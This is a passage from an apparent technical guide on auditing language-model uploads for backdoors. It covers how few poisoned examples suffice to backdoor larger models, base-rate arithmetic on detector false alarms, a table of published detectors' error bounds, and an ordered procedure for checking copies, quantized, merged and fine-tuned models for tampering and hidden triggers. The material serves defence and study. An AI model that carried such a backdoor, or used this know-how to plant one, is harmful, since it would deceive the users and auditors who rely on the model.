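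Larger models may make the problem worse, because fewer poisoned examples can be enough to backdoor them. With 15 poisoned examples, about 2.7% of the data, Lelle's backdoor worked in 96% of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 31% on the smaller one. GLM-5.3-Flash is 80 times as large as the 4-billion-parameter model that Petrowitsch and colleagues used, and Khilar's models were smaller still.

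The published error rates also provide little evidence about an undeclared direct edit combined with real fine-tuning. According to the formulas, a strong rank-one edit should stand out from a light fine-tune, but measuring the false-alarm rate would require running the same search on many harmless fine-tunes.

### Rare tampering and false alarms

Suppose that one upload in 10,000 has been tampered with, and that a test detects 95% of tampered models and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million uploads, 100 are tampered and 999,900 are harmless. The test flags 95 of the tampered models and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so the share of flagged models that are tampered is

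95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

More than 99% of the alarms are false. Catching more of the tampered models hardly helps, because a test that caught all 100 would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

No published test comes close to demonstrating such a rate. The last column of this table gives the highest false-alarm rate that is still compatible with each result at 95% confidence:

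| Test | Tampered models caught | Harmless models flagged | Highest compatible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar's detector, rescaled | All | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Hurtado's combined test for uncensored models | 53 of 57 | 5 of 37 | 26% |
| Classifier on 20 statistics, per base model | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 6% |

To show that a test's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would have to run it on about 30,000 harmless models without a false alarm.

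A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it also has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, both tests will flag about 90 tampered and 100 harmless models, so nearly half of the models flagged twice have been tampered with. Independence is a strong assumption, because an unusual but harmless fine-tune may trigger both tests.

The starting probability matters just as much. If an auditor already has reason to put the chance of tampering at one in ten, for example because the model card contradicts the weights, a single flag raises it to 91%. These tests are therefore more useful for investigating a particular model than for screening a whole hub.

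### The order of checks

Whatever the claim, the auditor should first record the commit, obtain the reference from the original developer, and compare the configuration, tokenizer and chat-template files. The auditor should then run the weight checks that take the least effort and are most conclusive.

If the downloaded model is claimed to be an exact copy, the auditor first compares its whole-file hashes with those of the base model. If one doesn't match, the auditor hashes each tensor and subtracts the base weights only from the tensors that differ. Any changed weight refutes the claim, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate how likely the change is to be malicious.

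To check a converted copy, the auditor undoes the converter's changes and repeats the quantization with the same tool and settings. If the calibration text is missing, the auditor quantizes the reference independently and, for each matrix, compares the singular values of the two rounding errors. If the full-precision source isn't the developer's own release, the auditor should treat it as a fine-tune and also compare the quantized suspect's outputs with those of a quantized copy of the base.

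To check a merged model, the auditor reruns the published merge recipe. If the result doesn't match the downloaded weights, or the recipe is missing, the auditor fits the mixing weights and examines the difference the fit leaves unexplained. The auditor then needs to check each parent model separately, as a fine-tune.

A fine-tune needs the longest sequence. Running an untrusted model can be risky, so the steps that don't require it come first:

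1. Use a lineage test to confirm the base, and find the direct parent if there is one.
2. Profile the weight difference and compare it with the model card. Look for an isolated rank-one change, a few unusually large entries, or changes in matrices that the declared method should have left alone.
3. If the publisher has released the data, code and settings, and the run is small enough, repeat the training and subtract the result.
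4. Otherwise, collect several harmless fine-tunes of the same base, rescale their weight differences and the suspect's to a common size, and look for directions and tokens that stand out only in the suspect.
5. Run the suspect and the reference on the same varied text, and compare the tokens whose scores rise most.
6. Add each candidate trigger to ordinary prompts, and check whether it changes the suspect's answers but not the reference's.
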